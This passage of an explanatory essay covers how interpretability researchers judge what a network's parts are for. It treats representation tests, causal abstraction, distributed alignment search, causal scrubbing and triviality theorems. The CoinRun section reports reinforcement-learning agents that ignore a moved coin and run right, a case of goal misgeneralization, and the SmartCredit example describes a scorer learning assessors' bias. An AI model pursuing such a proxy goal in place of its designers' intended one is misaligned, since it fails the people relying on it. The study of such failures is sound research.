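The difficulty returns with longer histories and larger parts. A weight's contribution at step 10,000 depends on how thousands of other weights have changed since the start, and a direction that holds the carry depends on many weights at once. The training record shows the effect of each small change but does not sort the changes into parts, so a researcher has to find the part some other way before asking what training kept it for. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related problem for theories that explain what internal states represent by what selection favoured. Such theories apply to systems that already use their states to guide behaviour, so they cannot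 explain how that use first arises without assuming it.

Finally, some of a network's structure serves no current purpose. Some of it is a by-product, such as a carry that is readable but unused. The selection account handles by-products well, since on that account they have no function. Leftovers from earlier in training are harder to handle. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned a form of addition by first memorising its training examples, then acquiring a general method, and only later losing the parts that had done the memorising. For a while, the network contained parts that were there because they had once lowered the loss, though the general method had made them unnecessary. Anyone who inferred the network's current procedure from that history would have given those parts too much importance.

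Gradient descent resembles selection closely enough to explain why weights have the values they do. The resemblance is less helpful for saying what a larger part of the network is for. Even a clear answer would be about what lowered the loss, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

### Whose purpose counts

Cappelen and Dever's running example shows how the effect that training favours can differ from the developers' purpose. They imagine SmartCredit, a network that scores loan applicants. Its developers want it to measure creditworthiness, but they train it on old cases and measure its error as the difference between its score and the one a human assessor gave. Suppose the assessors were unfairly hard on the self-employed. A part of the network that lowers self-employed applicants' scores would then have the effect that training favoured but work against the developers' purpose.

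Cappelen and Dever list three places where the purpose of an AI system might come from, and do not choose between them:

- **The designers' intentions.** SmartCredit is for measuring creditworthiness because that is what its makers had in mind.
- **The system's own "survival".** Here one looks for whatever corresponds to survival in an AI system. For SmartCredit it might be staying in use at the bank, in which case its purpose would be to give scores that keep the bank satisfied.
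- **The people and the system together.** The purpose belongs to the combination, perhaps the bank and SmartCredit deciding whom to lend to.

One suggestion is to choose the option that would let the people interpreting the system learn the most from it. This rule is sensible for its original purpose, which is deciding what an output means. But a developer who asks whether a network uses the mechanism she wanted has already chosen the designers' intentions as the standard, because her question is about them.

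### Harding's three conditions

Researchers also need a standard when they say what a part represents, because a representation can be wrong. Most who find that a direction affects the tens digit would go on to say that it represents the carry.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a way to test each:

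- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations, and checks it on new inputs.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task. The researcher reduces the information, disturbs everything else as little as possible, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. Take a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it uses information about singular and plural, removing that information should move the two towards 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would also be a change, but not one that supports the claim.
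- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to be wrong about the property. The researcher changes them to indicate the true value and checks whether the output improves.

Harding illustrates the last condition with a hypothetical case in which BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT is treating the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she alters the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping the probes' outputs for other properties roughly constant. She then checks whether BERT rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

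The original state is a mistake if it represents "verb", but it may instead represent "word that can serve as a verb". "Waltzes" is such a word, so the state would then be correct. The information and use conditions cannot rule out this second reading, because the activations may carry the same information and have the same effects under either description. The task favours "verb", because judging whether this sentence is grammatical depends on the word's role in it. Harding stipulates the task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Without that measure, the researcher could observe that her intervention changed BERT's answer, but not that it improved it.

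The same problem arises for whole procedures. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple procedure for comparing pairs of items, except that it treats one pair of different items as the same. Adding the exception to the procedure would make it match the network perfectly. Likewise, a network that gets only 27 + 35 wrong perfectly implements "add, except when the numbers are 27 and 35". Calling such an exception an error means preferring the less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons for this preference: a larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and correct it, or the simpler procedure may give better predictions.

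*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but omits the third, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. That may be right if the aim is to explain behaviour, since one can predict BERT's verdict on the waltzes from how its activations affect its output without ever calling those activations mistaken. But the claim that a part does its job properly requires the third condition.

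Harding could have taken the task from the network's history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory she draws on, does something like this with "task functions", robust behaviours that selection or learning has stabilised. But developers typically train a language model to predict text and then tune it with a different objective, so its history provides more than one standard. These standards can also differ from the one people care about. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a model that predicts the next token well is not misrepresenting anything by the standard of prediction. If a text repeats a popular falsehood, a continuation that also repeats it may be an excellent prediction.

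### The CoinRun agents

A well-known video game experiment shows how much the choice of standard matters. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only touching the coin earns a reward. Agents learn the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

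Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was elsewhere. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish the intended objective, which the reward specifies, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to pursue.

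They also examined the agent's two components separately: the actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor kept going right and passed through all 114 times it got that far. So the actor had learned to move right rather than to stop at the wall the critic had learned to value.

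The present causal role of the actor's mechanism is to move the agent to the right, past obstacles. On the training levels the mechanism contributes just as well to collecting coins, so a researcher could choose that capacity instead. Under either choice, moving the coin does not expose a malfunction, because it shows only that the agent can cross a level and cannot find a coin.

By the designers' standard, the mechanism is for getting the coin, and it fails when the coin moves. If the designers also wanted the agent to get the coin by locating it and steering towards it, then the agent never had the mechanism they intended, even on the training levels where it scored well.

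The selection account gives a less settled answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained that if all and only the flies around a frog are small, dark, flying things, selection cannot determine whether the frog represents flies or small, dark, flying things. Similarly, every agent that reached the coin in training also reached the end of the level. The reward offers a way to break this tie, because the program rewarded touching the coin and would not have rewarded reaching an empty corner. Training reinforced moving right because it led to coins, which suggests that the mechanism is for getting coins and fails when the coin is moved. But Neander held that the toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving things, even though they were useful because they helped toads catch flies. By analogy, the agent's mechanism is for moving right, and it still does so perfectly. Harding notes that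 philosophers on Neander's side usually deny that an uncooperative environment produces misrepresentation, and a level with a displaced coin is plausibly such an environment. Two people can therefore agree about the entire training history and still disagree about whether the agent has gone wrong.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives the selection account even less basis for identifying the mechanism's function. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward gives no reason to say that the mechanism was for reaching yellow objects rather than lines, or the reverse. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe the result as goal misgeneralization only on the condition that the agent's job is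 to collect lines, which only the trainers' intention, if they had one, can establish.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

*CoinRun* (2023) reported that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so a success rate means little without such a comparison. A different agent, which kept learning from the test levels without receiving any reward information there, turned back for a coin it had passed. In the same situation, the standard agent stayed at the far end, jumping up and down.

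These improved agents come closer to doing what the designers wanted. Their behaviour is good evidence that they don't follow the rule "always move right", but it doesn't show which procedure they do follow, just as correct sums don't show how they were calculated.

Judging whether a network carries out the intended function thus requires two of the three notions. The designers' intention determines what counts as success, and causal roles show whether the mechanism achieves it in the intended way. Selection history can help explain why a network learned the wrong thing and may suggest where to look for failures, but the judgment does not require it. If somebody copied the weights of a CoinRun agent into a blank network by hand, the copy would have no training history but would still run past the coin as the original does, so the designers would have the same reason to reject both.

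An intention has to be fairly specific to determine which function is the intended one. CoinRun's makers described the goal of the game as collecting the single coin at the end of the level, which leaves open what an agent should do when the coin is somewhere else. The reward makes clear that the agent should still get the coin, but neither the description nor the reward specifies how the agent should find it. A researcher who wants to test for an intended mechanism therefore has to write down the procedure, including its parts and the inputs it should handle, before looking for it in the network.

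## How the comparison becomes an experiment

To test whether a network follows a written procedure, a researcher has to describe both in the same terms and then change both in the same way. A convenient example is a psychology task called hierarchical equality, in which someone looks at two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both, and no if they match in only one. Geiger and colleagues report that people and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, but pigeons and some other animals have not. Some researchers thought the task required a symbolic procedure and that neural networks would not generalise correctly.

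### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means applying the mechanisms in order until every variable has a value.

The obvious procedure for the hierarchical equality task is a circuit with seven variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

- *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄ describe the four objects.
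- *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂ and 0 otherwise. *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄ and 0 otherwise.
- *C* is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, meaning that the relations match, and 0 if they differ.

A hard intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and lets the rest of the model run as before. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 0 and *C* = 0. If a researcher holds *B*₂ at 1, it no longer depends on *A*₃ and *A*₄, and *C* becomes 1. In an interchange intervention, the researcher copies the constant from a run on another input, called the source. The original input is called the base. Any source with an equal right pair, such as (0, 1, 1, 1), gives *B*₂ = 1.

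A neural network is already a causal model, in which the activations are the variables and the weights fix the mechanisms. Scientists studying a brain must first choose a mathematical description of it, and any claim about what the brain computes depends on that choice.

### When a procedure and a network match

Call the network *L*, for low-level, and the procedure *H*, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. The map τ turns a complete state of the network, with a value for every variable, into a complete state of the procedure. The map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the procedure. The procedure is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates,

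τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

Here Run(*L*, *i*) is the state that the network reaches when it runs under the intervention *i*, and Run(*H*, ω(*i*)) is the corresponding state of the procedure. For the left-hand side, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. For the right-hand side, she translates the intervention and then runs the procedure. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) paraphrases the condition, intervening and then abstracting should agree with abstracting and then intervening.

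Supplying an input counts as an intervention, so the equation requires correct outputs. It must also hold under changes to the interior. The two maps may leave some network states and some interventions untranslated, but every state of the procedure needs a counterpart in the network.

Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation. Each variable of the procedure has its own, non-overlapping group of network variables. Each group has an alignment map, a rule that determines which of the group's states count as which values of the procedure's variable. The remaining network variables have no counterpart in the procedure.

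### A small network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and one output *y*. The units in the first row compute differences within each pair:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)  *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)  *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Let *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, which is the size of the difference in the left pair, and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄, which is the size of the difference in the right pair. The second row computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output adds these four numbers with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and replaces a negative total with zero:

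*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*)

An output of zero means "relations match", and a positive output means "relations differ".

Geiger and colleagues match the circuit with this network by assigning *B*₁ to the units *h*₁ and *h*₂, and *B*₂ to *h*₃ and *h*₄. The alignment map assigns a pair of units the value 1 if they have the same activation and 0 if not. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second row.

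For the input (1, 1, 0, 1) used earlier, the left units are both 0 and the right units are 0 and 1, so *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and *y* = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "relations differ". Replacing the right units' activations with 0 and 0, their values on an input whose right pair is equal, lowers the output to 0, which means "relations match". The circuit predicts this, because changing *B*₂ from 0 to 1 changes *C* from 0 to 1.

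One success is not a proof, but this network is simple enough to check completely. Everything after the first row depends only on *p* and *q*, and with inputs of 0 and 1 there are four cases:

| Left pair | Right pair | *p* | *q* | *y* | Network's answer | *C* in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | match | 1 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | match | 1 |
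| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | differ | 0 |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | differ | 0 |

The network and the circuit therefore agree whichever inputs the researcher copies the units from.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that every match of this kind breaks down into three simplifications: dropping variables, as with the second row; merging several variables into one, as with *h*₃ and *h*₄; and merging values, as when the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different".

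Even in this simple case, the circuit and the network agree only under some interventions. Suppose a researcher sets both right units to 1 while the left pair is equal. The two units have the same activation, so the rule as stated would count them as "equal", and the circuit would predict a match. But *q* = 2 and *y* = 0.02, so the network's output indicates a difference. No input can produce that state, because the two differences cannot both be positive. Constructive abstraction therefore covers only interventions that insert states the network reaches on actual inputs.

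The match covers only inputs of 0 and 1, because the circuit takes no others. The network accepts any numbers, and on (0, 1, 0, 0.001) it gives about 0.008, which means "differ", although both pairs are unequal. In general, it goes wrong when both pairs are unequal but one difference is less than 1/199 of the other. These errors don't refute the match, but they would surprise somebody who remembered only that "the network compares the two relations".

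### Redescribing the network's state

The hand-built network keeps the two relations in separate units, which trained networks seldom do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a miniature example to show how this can mislead a researcher. Their network decides whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units, which contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

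*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂  *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "yes" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is about 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always right.

A researcher might propose that *h*₁ holds the first input and *h*₂ the second. To test this, she takes the base (0, 1) and copies *h*₁ from the source (1, 1). If the proposal were correct, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "yes". Instead it answers "no", because the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The proposal is wrong, but the two inputs are still separately present in the hidden layer. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates equal to *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the researcher copies the first new coordinate from the source and rotates the result forward again, the network answers "yes".

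In this theory, a translation is a redescription of the network's state, such as a rotation, from which one can always recover the original. A procedure is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted translation. Changing one coordinate of the redescribed state usually changes several neurons at once, and each of them still depends partly on the base input. This is more complicated than fixing a neuron at a constant, but the changes still combine as hard interventions do, so a researcher can alter two coordinates in either order and get the same result.

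Geiger, Harding and Icard use this relation to state their thesis about implementation exactly. A system implements a computation if and only if the computation is an abstraction under translation of the system, relative to a suitable class of translations. The choice of class matters a great deal, as they show with a second circuit for the hierarchical equality task, which has variables *D*₁ and *D*₂ in place of *B*₁ and *B*₂. *D*₁ is 1 if the left pair is equal. *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and *C* copies *D*₂, so no other variable depends on *D*₁.

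Although this does not look like a procedure that compares two relations, we can redescribe it as exactly the original circuit by renaming *D*₁ as *B*₁ and letting *B*₂ be 1 whenever *D*₁ = *D*₂. The redescription loses no information, but it makes intervening more complicated. To set *B*₁ to 0, someone has to fix *D*₁ at 0 and also rewire *D*₂ so that it is 1 when *A*₃ and *A*₄ differ and ignores the left pair.

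Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this an implementation in a minimal sense. They acknowledge that many people will feel it isn't one, and think this is because it seems like a poor explanation. If the thesis allowed any translation, it would count far more cases as implementations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a translation that matches them. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps.

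### Learning the match

For two hidden units, one can guess the rotation. For a layer with hundreds of activations, researchers search for it with distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced. The researcher chooses a procedure, a variable in it, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates that should hold the variable. A program then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

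1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activations of the chosen layer on each.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix *R*, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
3. Let the network finish its run on the base with the altered activations.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the procedure and note its answer, *y*\*.

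In symbols, the altered activations are

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹((*I* − *P*)*R h*(base) + *P R h*(source))

where *P* keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and *I* − *P* does the reverse. The loss for one pair is −log of the probability that the altered network gives to *y*\*. Gradient descent lowers the total loss by adjusting *R*. The weights of the network and the steps of the procedure stay fixed throughout, so training changes only the proposed match between them.

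The usual score for the result is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts. An exact match requires 100% accuracy on all pairs of inputs, and anything lower counts as an approximate match.

Researchers can run this test without writing down what each activation means. *PLOT* (2026), which finds matches with a different mathematical technique, optimal transport, points out that a swap needs only a specification of what to change in the network and how. Researchers can complete the alignment map afterwards by taking the matched part's state on each input to represent the value of the procedure's variable on that input. The match fails if two inputs produce the same state but different values.

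Several things affect how much evidence a given accuracy provides. In a task with two answers, coordinates that have no effect can still score about 50%, because the procedure predicts no change for about half of randomly chosen pairs. Swaps between an input and itself test only ordinary behaviour. The score also compares only the final outputs, whereas the equation for an exact transformation requires all the matched variables to agree.

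The score is also an average over whichever pairs the researcher chose. Geiger and colleagues could check every case in a hand-built network that compares pairs drawn from three shapes. Its 81 inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each relation, and 531,441 combinations when the two relations come from separate sources. Nobody can check every case for a language model, so the score is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works on statistical guarantees for such estimates that hold no matter when the tester stops sampling.

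A score of 95% might mean scattered errors or complete failure on one kind of input. To distinguish these cases, the method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looks for groups with at least 98% of the possible links. The match holds for inputs in such a group, and the method separates them from inputs on which the proposed variable explains the network less well.

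Later work extended the search to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) trained the program to find the number of coordinates as well as the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used distributed alignment search on a Llama model, and concluded that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which wrap around like the days of the week.

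### A trained network on the same task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the hierarchical equality task, with each object given as a list of random numbers. The networks were perfectly accurate, even on objects that were not in the training data. Reading the weights does not reveal how the networks solve the task.

The researchers compared three procedures, all of which solve the task. One computes both relations and then compares them, as the circuit does. Another computes only the left relation as a separate step and leaves everything else to the end. The third merely stores the identity of the first object before doing all the comparisons in one go. For each procedure they tried to match variables with groups of neighbouring neurons, then with rotated coordinates, and then with the groups of neurons closest to those rotated coordinates. These were the accuracies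 in the first layer:

| Procedure | Best group of neighbouring neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Left relation only | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Matching groups of neurons directly failed, but using a rotation succeeded. The search over neuron groups was not exhaustive. The group closest to the rotation scored 0.73 on the first procedure, which was better than any group the search had found but still far from a match. With rotations, even one coordinate per relation reached 0.88 in a network with 16 neurons per layer.

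The high score for "left relation only" is compatible with the score for "both relations". Dropping *B*₂ from the circuit gives the simpler procedure, so a network that implements the circuit implements both procedures, at different levels of detail. The informative comparison is with the third procedure, which gives equally correct answers but scored no better than chance.

The figures in the table somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they are the best of three runs and come from the same pairs of inputs that the program used to learn the rotation. A fairer estimate would use new pairs.

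As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. In small networks the accuracy stayed at chance, which they took as a sign that the method cannot create a behaviour from nothing. When the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input, accuracy rose, because the search had more random structure to exploit. A high score in a very wide layer therefore means less unless a random network of the same width scores low.

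Their second experiment shows that a perfect score does not always establish where a computation happens. They used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". The proposed procedure computes whether the first word implies the second and whether there is a negation, then reverses the first result if there is one. In the ninth layer, a rotation matched both of these variables with an accuracy of 1.00.

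The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the coordinates that they had matched with "the first word implies the second". These coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with accuracy up to 0.98. So the layer apparently stored the two words rather than a judgement about how they relate. The first test still gave a perfect score because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, which later layers can work out. The same check on the equality network scored 0.51. As far as rotations can show, its coordinates hold the relation between the objects but not the objects themselves.

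The procedure still formally abstracts BERT, because the alignment map can merge all word pairs with the same relation into one value. But the map then performs part of the computation that the procedure assigns to the network.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a different test, which checks that harmless replacements really are harmless. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. A researcher again proposes a procedure and matches its variables to parts of the network. The proposal implies that two kinds of replacement should make no difference to how well the network performs:

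- Replacing a part's activations with those from another input on which the matched variable has the same value.
- Replacing any activations that play no role in the proposal with those from a random input.

For instance, when the hand-built network runs on (1, 1, 0, 1), its right units have activations 0 and 1. A researcher may replace these with 1 and 0, the activations from an input whose right pair is (1, 0), because *B*₂ is 0 on both inputs. The output stays at 0.01. Distributed alignment search would instead insert a state with a different value of *B*₂ and check that the answer changes as predicted.

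The scrubbing program makes as many permitted replacements as it can in a single run. It starts from the output and works back to the inputs, choosing replacements at random at each step. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains. It uses the procedure only to determine which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervenes on the procedure itself.

The researchers took the replacement activations from other inputs to test whether certain activations carry relevant information. Setting activations to zero or to their average tests something else, since it can put the network into states it never normally reaches.

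Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In the researchers' explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and another head checks that no closing bracket comes too early. The explanation also detailed how the heads get this information. The researchers scored performance on a scale where the intact model gets 100% and a model facing randomly shuffled labels gets 0%. The scrubbed model scored 88% or 84% when they included the details for only one of the two checks, depending on which, and 72% when they included the details for both. The full explanation is therefore roughly right but incomplete.

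They also studied induction, in which a language model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" has occurred and the text now reads "Marie", induction makes "Curie" more likely. For a model with two layers of attention heads, the standard simple account of induction recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other routes for information. The revised account recovered 86%.

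Such percentages are hard to compare across explanations. A detailed explanation permits more replacements than a vague one, so it has more chances to fail. Every route the researchers added to the account of induction made the test easier to pass. An explanation that treated the whole network as a single part would score close to 100% without explaining how the network works.

Scrubbing and interchange interventions can catch different mistakes. Scrubbing randomises everything outside the explanation, so it tests the claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant. An interchange intervention leaves the rest alone, so it doesn't test that claim. But if an explanation includes a part that the network ignores, scrubbing will not reveal the error, because replacing that part's activations doesn't affect the network's output. An interchange intervention will reveal it, because the procedure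 predicts a changed answer and the network's answer stays the same.

Redwood Research also notes that scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, and that it can overrate an explanation that omits a component that harms performance on the tested inputs. Randomising that component may improve performance and hide losses elsewhere.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the work's main result was negative. He thought existing explanations did poorly under the method because they were bad explanations, and the team gave up interpretability research a few months later. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models.

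### What a pass shows

If a match reaches an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on a large set of inputs, a researcher can control the network in the procedure's terms on those inputs. She can make the network treat the right-hand pair as equal, whatever the objects are, and predict its answer. She can also change one relation without affecting the other.

The reverse inference is weaker. Developers can often steer a language model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, but this may push the model into states that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can work even through activations that are the same for every input. Such activations carry no information about the input, so they cannot hold a variable of the procedure whose value depends on the input. An interchange intervention would expose this, because swapping these activations between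 inputs would change nothing.

Control on the tested inputs does not guarantee control on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces. If she compares the two relations, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell whether two arrows point the same way. If she fails, her earlier success showed at most that she represents sameness for shapes and faces. Similarly, the matched coordinates in a network may hold a variable only for the kind of input that the researcher used to find them. A powerful search makes this more likely because it can fit peculiarities of those inputs.

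Some evidence suggests that a good match helps predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite a task in which a language model must say whether a price lies between two numbers. The currency should make no difference, but a model that handles Canadian dollars could still fail with Turkish lira. In the work they describe, which used only linear translations, locating the procedure's variables inside a model helped predict its behaviour on such variants. Roughly, the model was right when it had converted the new input into a form that its existing procedure could use.

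## What happens when any matching of parts is allowed

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. If no rotation works, a researcher can try a more complicated redescription of the network's state. But with enough freedom in choosing the redescription, she will find a match for almost any procedure, whether or not the network follows it. Philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

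### Rocks and walls

On the simplest account of computation, a system computes something if its states correspond to the stages of the computation. A calculator adds 5 and 7 because it goes from states that stand for 5 and 7 to a state that stands for 12. Richmond shows how a rock can meet the same condition. We let the rock's state at second 1 stand for 5, its state at second 2 for 7, and its state at second 3 for 12. If the next sum also contains a 5, we let "the state at second 1 or second 4" stand for 5. Any object that goes through three states in three seconds can add in this way.

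Hilary Putnam gave a general version of the argument in 1988. As Shagrir recounts, Putnam proved that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor.

Richmond explains why such results would ruin computational explanation. Scientists explain colour vision by saying that the brain contrasts the signals from different colour receptors instead of just adding them up. If the brain trivially did both, neither description would make a prediction of its own. And if a rock also computes addition, computing addition cannot explain why people can do arithmetic and rocks can't.

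The best-known reply, Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), argues that Putnam's proof relies on too weak a notion of implementation. The rock went through one sequence of states once, which doesn't show what it would have done with a 6 in place of the 5. Each of its states is also a state of the whole rock, so nobody can change the 5 while leaving the 7 alone. Chalmers requires the system to have a separate part for each component of the computation's state, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A cash register meets this requirement, unlike a rock. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* objects to making so much depend on what a system would have done. But a researcher studying a network usually wants to know what it would do with inputs she hasn't tried.

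Interchange interventions test the causal requirements Chalmers sets, since they change one part and compare the result with what the procedure predicts. Causal abstraction therefore seemed to avoid the triviality arguments about rocks and walls. But Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument, because it applies even to systems that meet these requirements.

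### A match for every procedure

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues rests on five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** There may be infinitely many inputs, but one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
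- **Every answer within reach.** In each layer, for each possible answer, there are activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- **Enough room.** The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable of the procedure its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network solves the task. Under them, any procedure that solves the task matches the network exactly after some translation of its layers. Every interchange intervention then has the predicted result, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

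Column addition shows how the proof works. Suppose that a network adds whole numbers from 0 to 99 by looking them up in a memorised table, and that a researcher wants to claim that it carries. She redescribes the state of one layer with two new coordinates, each of which encodes both numbers being added. For 27 + 35 the coordinates are (2735, 2735), and for 21 + 35 they are (2135, 2135). She declares that the first coordinate holds the carry. This works as an alignment map because the code determines whether there is a carry. The units digits in 2735 are 7 and 5, which produce a carry when added, while those in 2135 are 1 and 5, which do not.

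Next she copies the first coordinate from 21 + 35 into the run on 27 + 35, which gives (2135, 2735). No sum produces these mixed coordinates, so she can decide which activations they stand for. A network that carried would now answer 52, so she chooses activations on which this network answers 52, such as some very close to its activations on 20 + 32. She makes a similar choice for each of the 99,990,000 mixed pairs of codes that the 10,000 sums allow. Every intervention on the carry then succeeds, although the network only looks up sums.

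The general proof does this layer by layer. If some activations lead to an answer, all sufficiently similar activations lead to it too, so uncountably many activations lead to each answer. There are only countably many inputs and interventions, so there are always enough unused activations to choose from. The spare neuron in each layer preserves the full code for later layers.

The translation in this example performs the carrying itself. Whoever constructs it must already know what the procedure predicts for each mixed pair and which activations make the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They also point out that the theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone could learn one from a limited number of examples.

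### Matching procedures to untrained networks

The researchers compared three kinds of alignment map. An identity map leaves the neurons as they are and matches each variable to a group of them. A linear map rotates the activations first, as distributed alignment search usually does. A non-linear map passes the activations through an additional trained network, which can also run backwards to convert the altered state back into activations of the original neurons. Adding or widening layers in this network makes the map more powerful. The researchers scored every map on pairs of inputs not used to train it.

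On the hierarchical equality task, non-linear maps matched the two-relations procedure with close to perfect accuracy in every layer of a trained network. Linear maps matched it much less well in the third layer than in the first. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer keeps the two relations apart by the third layer.

The most powerful maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof suggests how this is possible. A random network still passes on its input in scrambled form and gives different answers for different activations. A powerful map can recover the objects, compare them, and choose activations that lead to the required answer.

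The exception was the procedure that stores only the identity of the first object, which stayed at about 50%, or chance level, with all three kinds of map. The network had apparently kept the information, since 1,280,000 random inputs all produced different activations. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it never got above 55%, even on the examples used for training. The map could memorise a small set but was not powerful enough for a large one. Activations were also much closer together for inputs with the same two relations than for inputs with different ones, which makes it hard to recover the individual objects.

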